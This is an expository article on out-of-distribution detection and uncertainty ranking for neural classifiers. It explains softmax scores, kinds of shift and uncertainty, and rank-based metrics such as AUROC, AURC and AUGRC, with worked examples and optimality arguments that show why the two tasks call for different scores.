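# Out-of-distribution detection and uncertainty ranking in neural classifiers

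## What is a classifier's score supposed to tell us?

A neural classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labelled examples, then use it on unlabelled inputs. It outputs a class every time, even when the photograph is too blurred to make out or shows something that is not on the list. So researchers attach a numerical score to each output, which a person or a program can use to decide whether to accept the output or send it for checking. Papers differ on whether a higher score means more or less doubt. Below, a higher score always means a more doubtful or less familiar input.

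A classifier's score has two main uses. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it should flag inputs unlike the training data. In uncertainty ranking, it should rank predictions from most to least doubtful. The two tasks are easy to confuse because they use the same networks and often the same formulas.

### From photograph to label

Take a network with three classes, cat, dog and frog, and give it a photograph of a cat. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that comes out of the last hidden layer holds the image's features. A final layer combines the features into one number per class, the logit. Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

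$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The network outputs the class with the largest one, cat.

That largest value, 0.87, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). One minus the MSP, here 0.13, is the simplest uncertainty score. Other scores use values from other points in the chain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) groups the common scores into those that measure distances between features and those that work from the logits. The MSP belongs to the second group.

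Softmax probabilities are a poor guide to confidence if read literally. The exponential grows fast, so raising the cat logit from 4 to 5 lifts the cat probability from 0.87 to 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of networks' high-confidence mistakes to this fast growth. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its top probability averaged 91%. Softmax also has no entry for "none of these" and divides a total probability of one among the known classes. An airplane must therefore be classified as a cat, a dog or a frog, possibly with high probability if it shares the features that separate those classes.

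### Inputs from elsewhere

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A selfie is a semantic shift because its class was absent from training. In a covariate shift, the class is known and only its appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two kinds of shift as separate axes. A vision system trained without a bicycle class faces a semantic shift when a bicycle appears. The same system faces a covariate shift at night, when it sees familiar classes in unfamiliar light, and its accuracy may well drop.

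OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD, since it is a new class but still an animal in a similar kind of picture. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD. They dislike the word "near", with some reason, because an ape of a breed missing from the training set is even nearer, and OOD benchmarks have mostly left such cases out.

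Researchers don't all use "OOD" in the same sense. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because a classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. Yang and colleagues confirm that most work in the field looks for new classes, but they allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where one may want a model to decline any input that departs at all from its training data. The plain definition matches the broader sense, in which either kind of shift makes an input OOD.

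Even then, the border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the brightness increased, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No level of brightness marks the point where the photographs stop being in-distribution. A new class is a clearer case, because a picture of a dinosaur has no correct label among the ten.

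### Chance and ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or, for a classifier, from noise in the labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word, while no further information would settle the coin flip in advance. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% or can give 20% as a rough guess based on little data.

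The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty began in risk analysis and reliability engineering. Machine learning researchers adopted it in the 2010s, usually describing epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could remove. That description is roughly right, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman warned that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is blurry. Two classes may overlap when the data record one measurement per object and separate cleanly once someone adds another, so uncertainty that looked like chance can turn out to come from missing information.

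Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a toy problem to prove that more data of the same kind may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. The problem has two regions of inputs, A and B, and a hidden bit. Labels in A are coin flips that carry no information about the bit, while every label in B equals the bit. The model is trained only on data from A and must predict a label in B. Its uncertainty is epistemic because a single labelled example from B would remove it, but no number of examples from A would reduce it. The same can be true of uncertainty about an input from outside the training distribution.

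Researchers also disagree about what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a case where only two candidate models remain, and they make contradictory predictions with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain, because the data have ruled out nearly all of them.

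### Three questions

People want a score to answer at least three different questions about an input.

1. Does this input come from elsewhere?
2. Is this prediction wrong?
3. How much better could a prediction here be?

Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the input and the training distribution. Prediction errors also depend on the classifier, so switching to another network changes which inputs are misclassified but not which are OOD.

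The third question is about regret, the predictor's expected loss at an input minus the loss of the best possible predictor there. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write the total expected loss at an input $x$ as

$$T^*(x) = A^*(x) + E^*(x)$$

where $A^*$ is the loss that even the best predictor would suffer (the aleatoric part) and $E^*$ is the regret. Suppose fifty people label a murky little photograph, thirty say cat and twenty say dog, and we take those shares as the true probabilities. The best possible predictor outputs cat and is wrong 40% of the time. A network that also outputs cat has zero regret, although its prediction is still quite likely to be wrong. A network that outputs dog is wrong 60% of the time and has a regret of 0.2. A score that is meant to catch errors should rank this photograph as doubtful for both networks. A score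 that is meant to find regret should pass over it for the first network and flag it for the second.

(The choice of loss matters here. If the first network gives cat a probability of 0.99, it has no regret as long as only the label counts. It has plenty under a loss that also punishes misplaced probability.)

### Where unfamiliar and wrong come apart

Leave regret aside for a moment. Familiarity and correctness give four combinations.

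| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled cat | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled as something else |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The cat photograph, heavily brightened and still labelled cat | A dog, given to a classifier that has only trucks and cars |

A perfect OOD detector flags the bottom row, and a perfect error detector flags the right-hand column. Both flag the dog, and neither flags the ordinary cat. Only the OOD detector flags the brightened cat, and only the error detector flags the frog. The cat and the frog are CIFAR-10 test images from Guérin and colleagues, whose network labels the cat correctly even at the strongest brightening but mislabels the frog with no brightening.

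In a deployed system, these disagreements have different consequences. An OOD detector that rejects the brightened cat discards a correct prediction, so the system answers less often than it could. One that accepts the frog lets an error through, which is worse if the classifier is steering a vehicle. If all unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, rejecting them never discards a correct prediction, because no available label is right. The detector can still accept familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

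To measure how common these errors are, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels, then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. On tests with new classes, which should suit such a detector best, the median share caught was below 93% over 18 experiments, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed more on covariate shifts. The exact shares depend on the mix of ID and OOD inputs in the test and on the network's accuracy, but no improvement in OOD detection would bring the missed share to zero.

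An input can be unfamiliar to a classifier without being much harder to classify, as Hendrycks and Gimpel found with speech. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds and mixed background noise into the test recordings. Its error was 29.69% on clean speech and averaged 30.43% on the noisy recordings. They then measured how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated noisy recordings from clean ones, using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here a noisy recording) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 50%. For restaurant noise, MSP reached 68%, while a separate module trained on other kinds of noise to tell distorted from clean audio reached 95%. MSP was therefore poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs here, but the noise caused few extra errors for it to predict.

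### One baseline, several fields

That same paper was the first to join the two tasks. Hendrycks and Gimpel posted it in 2016 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2017. They described predicting whether a classifier is wrong and predicting whether an input comes from a different distribution as "related problems", and proposed MSP for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back at least to 1970.

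MSP did well on both problems. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 93% for detecting mistakes and 95% for detecting photographs of scenes from another dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 87% and 91%. The digit classifier's average confidence of 91% on noise images was misleading as a probability, but ranking images by MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits tended to get even higher values.

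The results also suggest that success on one problem does not guarantee success on the other. For the digit classifier, MSP scored 97% at detecting mistakes and 85% at detecting typeface letters from outside the training set. For a film review classifier, the order was reversed, with 82% for mistakes and 95% for reviews of other products. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the difficulty of each test depends on which outside data the experimenters chose.

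Follow-up work soon addressed the problems separately. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) built on the MSP baseline but addressed only OOD detection. Its method, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing the softmax, to widen the gap between the scores of ID and OOD inputs. In its headline result, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID fell from 34.7% to 4.3%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Yang and colleagues point out that the resulting score may no longer be meaningful as a measure of confidence in the prediction.

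In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues counted four largely separate fields that use different metrics and baselines, but whose papers begin with much the same aim of catching a classifier's silent failures. Misclassification detection tests whether a score separates right from wrong predictions. OOD detection tests whether it separates data inside the training distribution from data outside it. Selective classification lets the model abstain and tracks the error rate on the remaining inputs. Predictive uncertainty quantification evaluates the predicted probabilities themselves. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual test for OOD detection rewards a score for keeping familiar inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong, as with the frog in the table above. This is a fair objection to papers that aim to catch failures, but it has less force when the aim is to notice new kinds of input, for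 example to collect them for labelling.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, still describe OOD detection and failure prediction as two communities with their own benchmarks and algorithms. They propose asking first whether the input is in-distribution and, if it is, whether the label can be trusted. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise says that the two have similar aims but face different difficulties, and that methods tuned for OOD detection tend to do less well at finding failures.

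Researchers were late to include regret in these comparisons because most datasets give only one label per image, which is not enough to tell how well the best possible predictor would do. They often tested measures of epistemic uncertainty on OOD detection instead. Paplhám and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a different task, with a different best score even when every probability is known. To measure regret directly, they used data such as CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

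## What does a rank-based evaluation measure?

A rank-based evaluation measures how well an uncertainty score orders inputs. A score of 0.13 for a single photograph can be judged only against the scores of other inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) make this point in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* about selective prediction, where a model abstains on its most doubtful inputs and performance depends only on how the score orders them. Most tests of OOD detection work the same way. The evaluator sorts a test set by the score and checks whether the inputs that belong near the top are there. Which inputs belong there depends on the task, so the choice of task can reverse a comparison between scores.

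### Seven inputs in two orders

Suppose a test set has seven inputs. Inputs a to e are ID, and the classifier labels a, b and c correctly but d and e incorrectly. Inputs f and g are OOD and belong to new classes. Score U ranks the inputs from most to least doubtful as f, g, a, b, d, c, e, and score V ranks them as d, e, f, a, g, b, c.

For a small test set, we can calculate the AUROC by hand as the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case ranks higher, counting a tie as half. With the OOD inputs as positives and the ID inputs as negatives, there are ten pairs. U ranks the OOD input higher in all ten, so its AUROC is 1. V ranks f above a, b and c, and g above b and c. That is five pairs out of ten, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as expected from guessing.

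If we leave out f and g and treat the wrong predictions, d and e, as the positives, U orders only one of the six pairs correctly, by placing d above c, while V orders all six correctly. We can also count d, e, f and g all as failures, since no available label is correct for f or g.

| Test | Positives | Negatives | AUROC of U | AUROC of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD against ID | f, g | a, b, c, d, e | 1.00 | 0.50 |
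| Wrong against right, ID only | d, e | a, b, c | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| All failures against right | d, e, f, g | a, b, c | 0.58 | 0.92 |

An AUROC is hard to interpret until one knows which inputs were the positives and which the negatives.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so benchmarks often also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then reports the share of ID inputs it also flags. With only two OOD inputs, the detector must flag both to reach 95%. U flags both without flagging any ID inputs, so its rate is 0%. V has to flag everything down to g, including the ID inputs d, e and a, so its rate is 60%.

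Some papers use the same name with the roles of ID and OOD swapped. In the ODIN result in the previous section, for example, the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images, and the reported figure is the share of OOD images it also accepts. By that definition, V's rate is 100%, because the ID input d is at the top of its order. Swapping the roles doesn't change AUROC but can change this rate a lot, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

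### Errors against coverage

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as inputs are accepted one by one, from least to most uncertain. The area under this curve (AURC) is the mean of the error rates after each acceptance, and lower is better. U ranks the five ID inputs e, c, d, b, a, so the error rates are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 2/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is 0.61. V ranks both misclassified inputs last, so its error rates are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and its AURC is 0.13. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines AURC as this plain mean and interprets it as the expected error rate when coverage is chosen at random.

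Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as an error rate in which some errors weigh more than others:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \ell_i, \qquad \alpha_i = H_n - H_{n-r_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, $r_i$ is the input's position counted from the most doubtful, and $H_m$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, with $H_0 = 0$. For five inputs, the weights are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. U's mistakes are in positions three and five, so its AURC is (0.78 + 2.28)/5 = 0.61, as before. The weights average 1, so the expected AURC of a random order equals the error rate, which is 0.40 here.

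In a large test set, a mistake halfway down the ranking has a weight of 0.69, while one ranked safer than 99% of the predictions has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues also show that AURC computed from a finite sample is in general biased, though the bias disappears as the sample grows.

AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the order. Even V's ideal order gives an AURC of 0.13, because two of the five predictions are wrong. For a large test set, an accuracy of $a$ and an ideal order give an AURC of $(1-a) + a \ln a$. At 70% accuracy this is about 0.050. A classifier with 95% accuracy and random scores also has an AURC of 0.050, so AURC alone doesn't show how well a classifier ranks its predictions.

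AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its predictions, which Jaeger and colleagues see as an advantage. Some uncertainty methods change how the network is trained and therefore which mistakes it makes, so each method's AUROC is computed with a different set of positives. A method that causes extra, easily detected mistakes can then get a higher AUROC than one that avoids them, whereas AURC penalizes the extra mistakes. This is a good argument for using AURC to choose a whole system, classifier included, but not for using it to measure how well a score orders a given classifier's predictions.

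For that question one can rescale AURC:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{ideal}}}$$

The ideal order now scores 0, and a random order scores 1 on average. V scores 0 and U scores about 1.8, which is worse than random. Paplhám and colleagues use this form because many of the methods they compare come with their own predictor.

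### An area with even weights

Even after normalising, a mistake's weight in the AURC rises steeply towards the safe end of the ranking. Suppose one score ranks the classifier's two mistakes second and third most uncertain among five ID inputs, and another ranks them first and fourth. Both scores put four of the six pairs of a mistake and a correct prediction in the right order, so they have the same AUROC, and the classifier's accuracy is also the same. But their AURCs are 0.25 and 0.30, because the second score places a mistake closer to the safe end.

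Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to this. (Jaeger, who had recommended AURC two years earlier, is one of them.) They trace the problem to the denominator of selective risk. When the model has accepted only a handful of inputs, a single mistake is a large share of them. They divide by the size of the whole test set instead, which gives the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. The area under that curve is the AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". When a prediction is simply right or wrong, it has a closed form:

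$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where AUROC is for wrong against right predictions. This is half the chance that two randomly drawn predictions are both wrong, or that one is wrong and looks safer than the right one. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better. In the example U gets 0.28, V gets 0.08, and a random order would average 0.20. The two scores that differed on AURC both get 0.16.

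The formula also shows that AUGRC and AUROC always rank scores in the same order if the classifier is fixed. AUGRC is useful when the classifiers differ or when some mistakes are worse than others.

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six real datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, the top three differed on five of the six. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, AURC ranked a method higher even though it was worse in both accuracy and AUROC. The better method made 446 mistakes, and a few of the most confident ones accounted for its worse AURC. Many of those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC was partly measuring label noise.

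The steep weights are a drawback for benchmarking, but selective risk itself is useful. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know the error rate among accepted scans, and Traub and colleagues agree that selective risk is the right measure at a fixed threshold. Someone who already knows the coverage they need should report the selective risk at that coverage rather than either area.

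### Targets that come in degrees

Regret is a number rather than a yes or no. To compare a score with such a target, researchers often use a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The two common ones, without ties, are Spearman's $\rho$ and Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

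where $d_i$ is the difference between an input's positions in the two orders. Say four photographs have regrets of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. A score that swaps the top two and gets the rest right has a $\rho$ of 0.80 and a $\tau$ of 0.67. A score that moves the top photograph to the bottom and keeps the others in order has a $\rho$ of −0.20 and a $\tau$ of 0. Spearman's formula squares the distances, so it penalises one long move more heavily.

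AUROC is closely related to $\tau$. If the target has only two values, only pairs of one positive and one negative count, and 2 × AUROC − 1 is the share of these pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly.

Schubert, Wojdanowski and colleagues (2012) warn in *On Evaluation of Outlier Rankings and Outlier Scores* that neither correlation suits outlier detection well. A swap between two ordinary points counts as much as a swap at the top, although ordinary points are far more numerous and their order is mostly noise. Ranking by regret raises the same concern if regret is close to zero on most inputs. One alternative is to keep the area under a coverage curve but change what it averages. Paplhám and colleagues replace the error rate with regret, while Hofman and colleagues use losses that also penalise misplaced probability.

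### What the order leaves out

None of these measures changes if one squares a positive score, takes its logarithm or applies any other strictly increasing function, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Schubert and colleagues give an example with eight points, four of them outliers. One detector gives the outliers scores of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.3 and the other points at most 0.1. A second gives the outliers 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and the other points 0. Both have a perfect AUROC, but a user who sets the threshold at 0.2 catches four outliers with the first detector and two with the second.

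For the same reason, a rank-based result does not measure calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Jaeger and colleagues stress that calibration and ranking are independent. In the example, the classifier is right on three of five ID inputs. If it reports a confidence of 0.6 for each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. If it reports 0.99 for a, b and c and 0.98 for d and e, the ranking is ideal, but the confidence in d and e is far too high because both predictions are wrong.

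Whether a score needs to be calibrated depends on how it is used. One can set a threshold on labelled validation data to reject the most doubtful 20% of inputs, or to keep errors below 5%, without interpreting the score as a probability. Jaeger and colleagues found that such error limits held on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones. Calibration is necessary when a doctor reads "80%" on a screen and takes it to be the probability that the prediction is correct.

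Dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common calibration step, can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability (MSP). With two classes the order stays the same, but with three or more, inputs can swap places depending on how their remaining probability is spread among the other classes. The recalibrated MSP is then a different score and needs its own test.

Rounding can also destroy part of the order. If the top logit is far above the rest, the computer may round the top probability to exactly 1, so many inputs tie. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect for a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10. With the same network and images, the AUROC for wrong against right predictions was 69% with 16-bit numbers, 86% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers. If a new score outperforms MSP by a few points in such a test, the gain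 may come only from avoiding the rounding.

The handling of ties also affects AURC. One earlier program accepted tied inputs one at a time in an arbitrary order, which added noise to the result. The revised program by Jaeger and colleagues accepts them together.

### Over inputs or over methods

Papers on uncertainty use rank correlation for two purposes, and the reported numbers look alike. They compute it over inputs, such as photographs or sentences, to measure how well a score's ordering of those inputs matches a target or another score. They also compute it over scoring methods to measure how similar two rankings of those methods are.

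U and V rank the seven inputs in almost unrelated orders, with a Spearman correlation of −0.07. If we rank the methods instead, U comes first for OOD detection and V comes first for finding mistakes among ID inputs, so the correlation between the two tasks' rankings is −1. With only two methods, it could only have been 1 or −1.

Paplhám and colleagues report correlations over inputs and over methods in one table. For networks trained on the annotators' label distributions in a dataset called Pig, the expected loss and the regret have a median correlation of 0.50 over inputs. When methods are ranked by how well they order inputs by expected loss, and again by how well they order them by regret, the two rankings of methods correlate at 0.81. The same methods can evidently do well on two tasks even when the tasks require many inputs to be ordered differently.

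Correlations over methods usually rest on few data points. With 14 methods, as in this benchmark, Spearman's $\rho$ has to reach roughly 0.54 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Rankings can also change when the networks are retrained. Paplhám and colleagues retrained theirs from different random starting points and compared the two resulting rankings of methods by regret. The rankings correlated at 0.93 on CIFAR-10H but at 0.02 on a set of MRI images, so a low correlation between the MRI ranking and the ranking on another task would be uninformative.

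### Ranking many methods at once

A paper that compares twenty scores on a dozen datasets needs some way to tell a real winner from a lucky one. Averaging the raw results doesn't work well, because a typical AURC on a hard dataset can be many times larger than on an easy one. The Friedman test avoids this by ranking the methods within each dataset, or block, and comparing their average ranks. For $k$ methods, $N$ blocks and average ranks $\bar R_j$, the statistic is

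$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

The Friedman statistic is zero when all methods have the same average rank. Suppose three methods have average ranks of 1.25, 2 and 2.75 on four datasets. The statistic is 4.5, below the usual 5% threshold of 5.99, even though the best method may have won on three of the four datasets. With the same average ranks on eight datasets, the statistic is 9.0, which is high enough to reject the hypothesis that the methods are equally good.

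That result doesn't show which methods differ, so a post-hoc test compares them in pairs. Twenty methods make 190 pairs, and at the 5% level nine or ten of these would look different by chance. To limit such false positives, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest to be below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.

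*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) uses the Friedman test and Conover's pairwise test with the Holm correction. It reports groups of methods that don't differ significantly, rather than a single winner. These groups may overlap, because method A may be statistically indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A is significantly better than C.

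They acknowledge that the procedure assumes a result for every method in every block, and that another post-hoc test might produce slightly different groups. Their blocks also differ by metric as well as by dataset and training method, so the same network's AURC and AUGRC count separately although they are far from independent. Some of the differences may therefore be less certain than the p-values indicate.

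Traub and colleagues accounted for chance differently, by resampling each test set 500 times with replacement, ranking the methods on every resample and comparing them in pairs. This shows whether a ranking would hold on another sample from the same dataset, but not whether it would hold on a different dataset, which is closer to what the Friedman test addresses.

### Who chose the positives?

An OOD result depends on which OOD inputs the experimenters chose. In the example, V's AUROC would be 0.60 if f were the only OOD input and 0.40 if g were. Labels such as "near" and "far" don't fully specify the choice, because the same dataset can get different labels for different training sets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped OOD datasets by their distance from the training data, using the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Photographs of house numbers were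 in the middle group for CIFAR-10 and in the far group for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

Another objection, from Jaeger and colleagues, is that OOD benchmarks test how well a method detects labelled outliers, not the classifier's failures. They accept outlier labels when there is no classification task, as in anomaly detection on unlabelled data.

In the example, V loses five of its ten pairs in the OOD test, four of them because it ranks a misclassified ID input, d or e, above an OOD input. Those four are hardly errors for someone who wants to catch failures. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving ID mistakes out of tests on new classes, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do so. Leaving out d and e raises V's AUROC from 0.50 to 0.83 without any change to the score.

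More generally, Jaeger and colleagues want evaluators to use the classifier's own failures as positives, over a wide range of shifts. The result of this protocol also depends on how many failures of each kind the test includes. With one copy each of f and g, V beats U by 0.92 to 0.58 when all failures count. With ten copies of each, U wins by 0.92 to 0.85. An evaluator who pools different kinds of failure should state their proportions and preferably also report each kind separately.

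### How far the measures agree

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, checked how often different metrics favour the same uncertainty methods. They trained a multilingual language model to separate simple sentences from complex ones and applied a range of these methods to its predictions. For each of five languages, they computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the metrics' results across methods.

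AUROC for separating wrong from right predictions agreed most closely with normalised AURC, with a $\tau$ between 0.57 in Russian and 0.80 in Hindi. Ignoring ties, the two metrics ordered a random pair of results differently 10% to about 20% of the time. With plain AURC, $\tau$ was lower, between 0.32 and 0.55. Many other pairs of metrics had a $\tau$ close to zero. For AUROC and expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, it was between −0.17 and 0.

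Much of this is to be expected, because a metric that uses only the order need not correlate with one that measures calibration, and plain AURC also reflects differences in accuracy between the trained models. Khallaf and Sharoff also measured the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, after it had abstained on the 5% of sentences ranked most uncertain. This score's correlation with AUROC was between 0.01 and 0.34. AUROC summarises the whole order, while the F1 score after abstention depends on which few sentences are at the top. The exact values come from one model on one two-class task and may differ elsewhere, but anyone who plans to send 5% of inputs to a human should measure the gain at 5% directly.

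## Why do the two tasks call for different orderings?

The best order of inputs for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is generally not the best order for uncertainty ranking, so the two tasks need different scores. This would be true even if we knew exactly how often each input occurs in the training distribution and among OOD data, and how probable each label is for that input.

We can check this with a small example in which each input is a single number $x$. Two equally common classes, "left" and "right", follow normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and unit variance. Their mixture is the in-distribution (ID) density $p_{\text{id}}$. OOD inputs belong to neither class, and their density $p_{\text{ood}}$ is normal with mean 6 and unit variance. The best classifier outputs "left" when $x < 0$ and "right" when $x > 0$, and misclassifies 2.3% of ID inputs.

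### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A detector has a limited budget of false alarms. Say it may flag 5% of ID inputs and should catch as many OOD inputs as possible. Flagging a small region of inputs uses up budget in proportion to the share of ID inputs there, and it catches the share of OOD inputs there. The catch per unit of budget is the density ratio:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

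The detector should therefore flag the regions with the highest ratio first and stop when the budget runs out. If it flagged a low-ratio region and skipped a high-ratio one, swapping them would catch more OOD inputs without flagging more ID inputs. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933. In the example, a region around $x=6$ that holds one in a million ID inputs holds about 0.6% of the OOD inputs, while a region around $x=2$ with the same share of ID inputs holds fewer than one in a billion OOD inputs.

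The order is the same for every budget, so the density ratio also has the highest possible AUROC and the lowest false-positive rate at 95% true positives. Paplhám and colleagues add that it remains the best score when we assign a penalty to each kind of mistake instead of fixing a budget, since the penalties change only the threshold.

The formula contains no labels and no classifier, so relabelling the training set or replacing the network would leave the best order unchanged.

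### Abstaining from likely errors

For a system that may abstain, we can decide each input separately. Answering costs the expected loss of the prediction $\hat y(x)$, called the conditional risk:

$$r(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\ell(y, \hat y(x))$$

If abstaining incurs a fixed loss $\varepsilon$, the system should abstain whenever $r(x) > \varepsilon$ (Chow's rule, 1970). When a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a right one incurs none, $r(x)$ is the probability that the prediction is wrong. For the best classifier, that is one minus the largest class probability. A system that must answer a fixed share of inputs should also rank them by $r(x)$, since dropping the riskiest inputs lowers the average loss the most.

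One minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) estimates this risk, as Franc, Paplhám and Prusa (2024) point out in *SCOD*. It uses the network's probabilities in place of the true ones, so it has a clear justification as an error score but, so far, none as an OOD score.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma leads to Chow's order too. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats abstention as a test between rightly and wrongly classified inputs, for which the best score is again a ratio of densities. By Bayes' theorem, with $R$ for the classifier's overall error rate,

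$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)}{p_{\text{right}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1-r(x)} \cdot \frac{1-R}{R}$$

The last factor is a constant, so the ratio increases with $r(x)$ and ranks the inputs in Chow's order. The same lemma therefore applies to both tasks, and the orderings differ only because the tasks count different inputs as positives.

Here are both scores at three points of the example. The error probability treats each input as if it were ID.

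| $x$ | Density ratio | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.5 |
| 2 | $7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 6 | 6,000 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The two scores rank all positive inputs in opposite orders. An input at 0 lies midway between the classes, so both labels are equally likely, but OOD inputs almost never occur there. An input at 6 is almost certainly OOD, but if it did come from one of the two classes, that class would be "right". For negative inputs the two orders agree, because both scores fall as inputs get farther from zero.

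Each score does badly on the other's task:

| Score | AUROC, OOD against ID | AUROC, wrong against right, ID only |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Probability of error | 0.002 | 0.96 |

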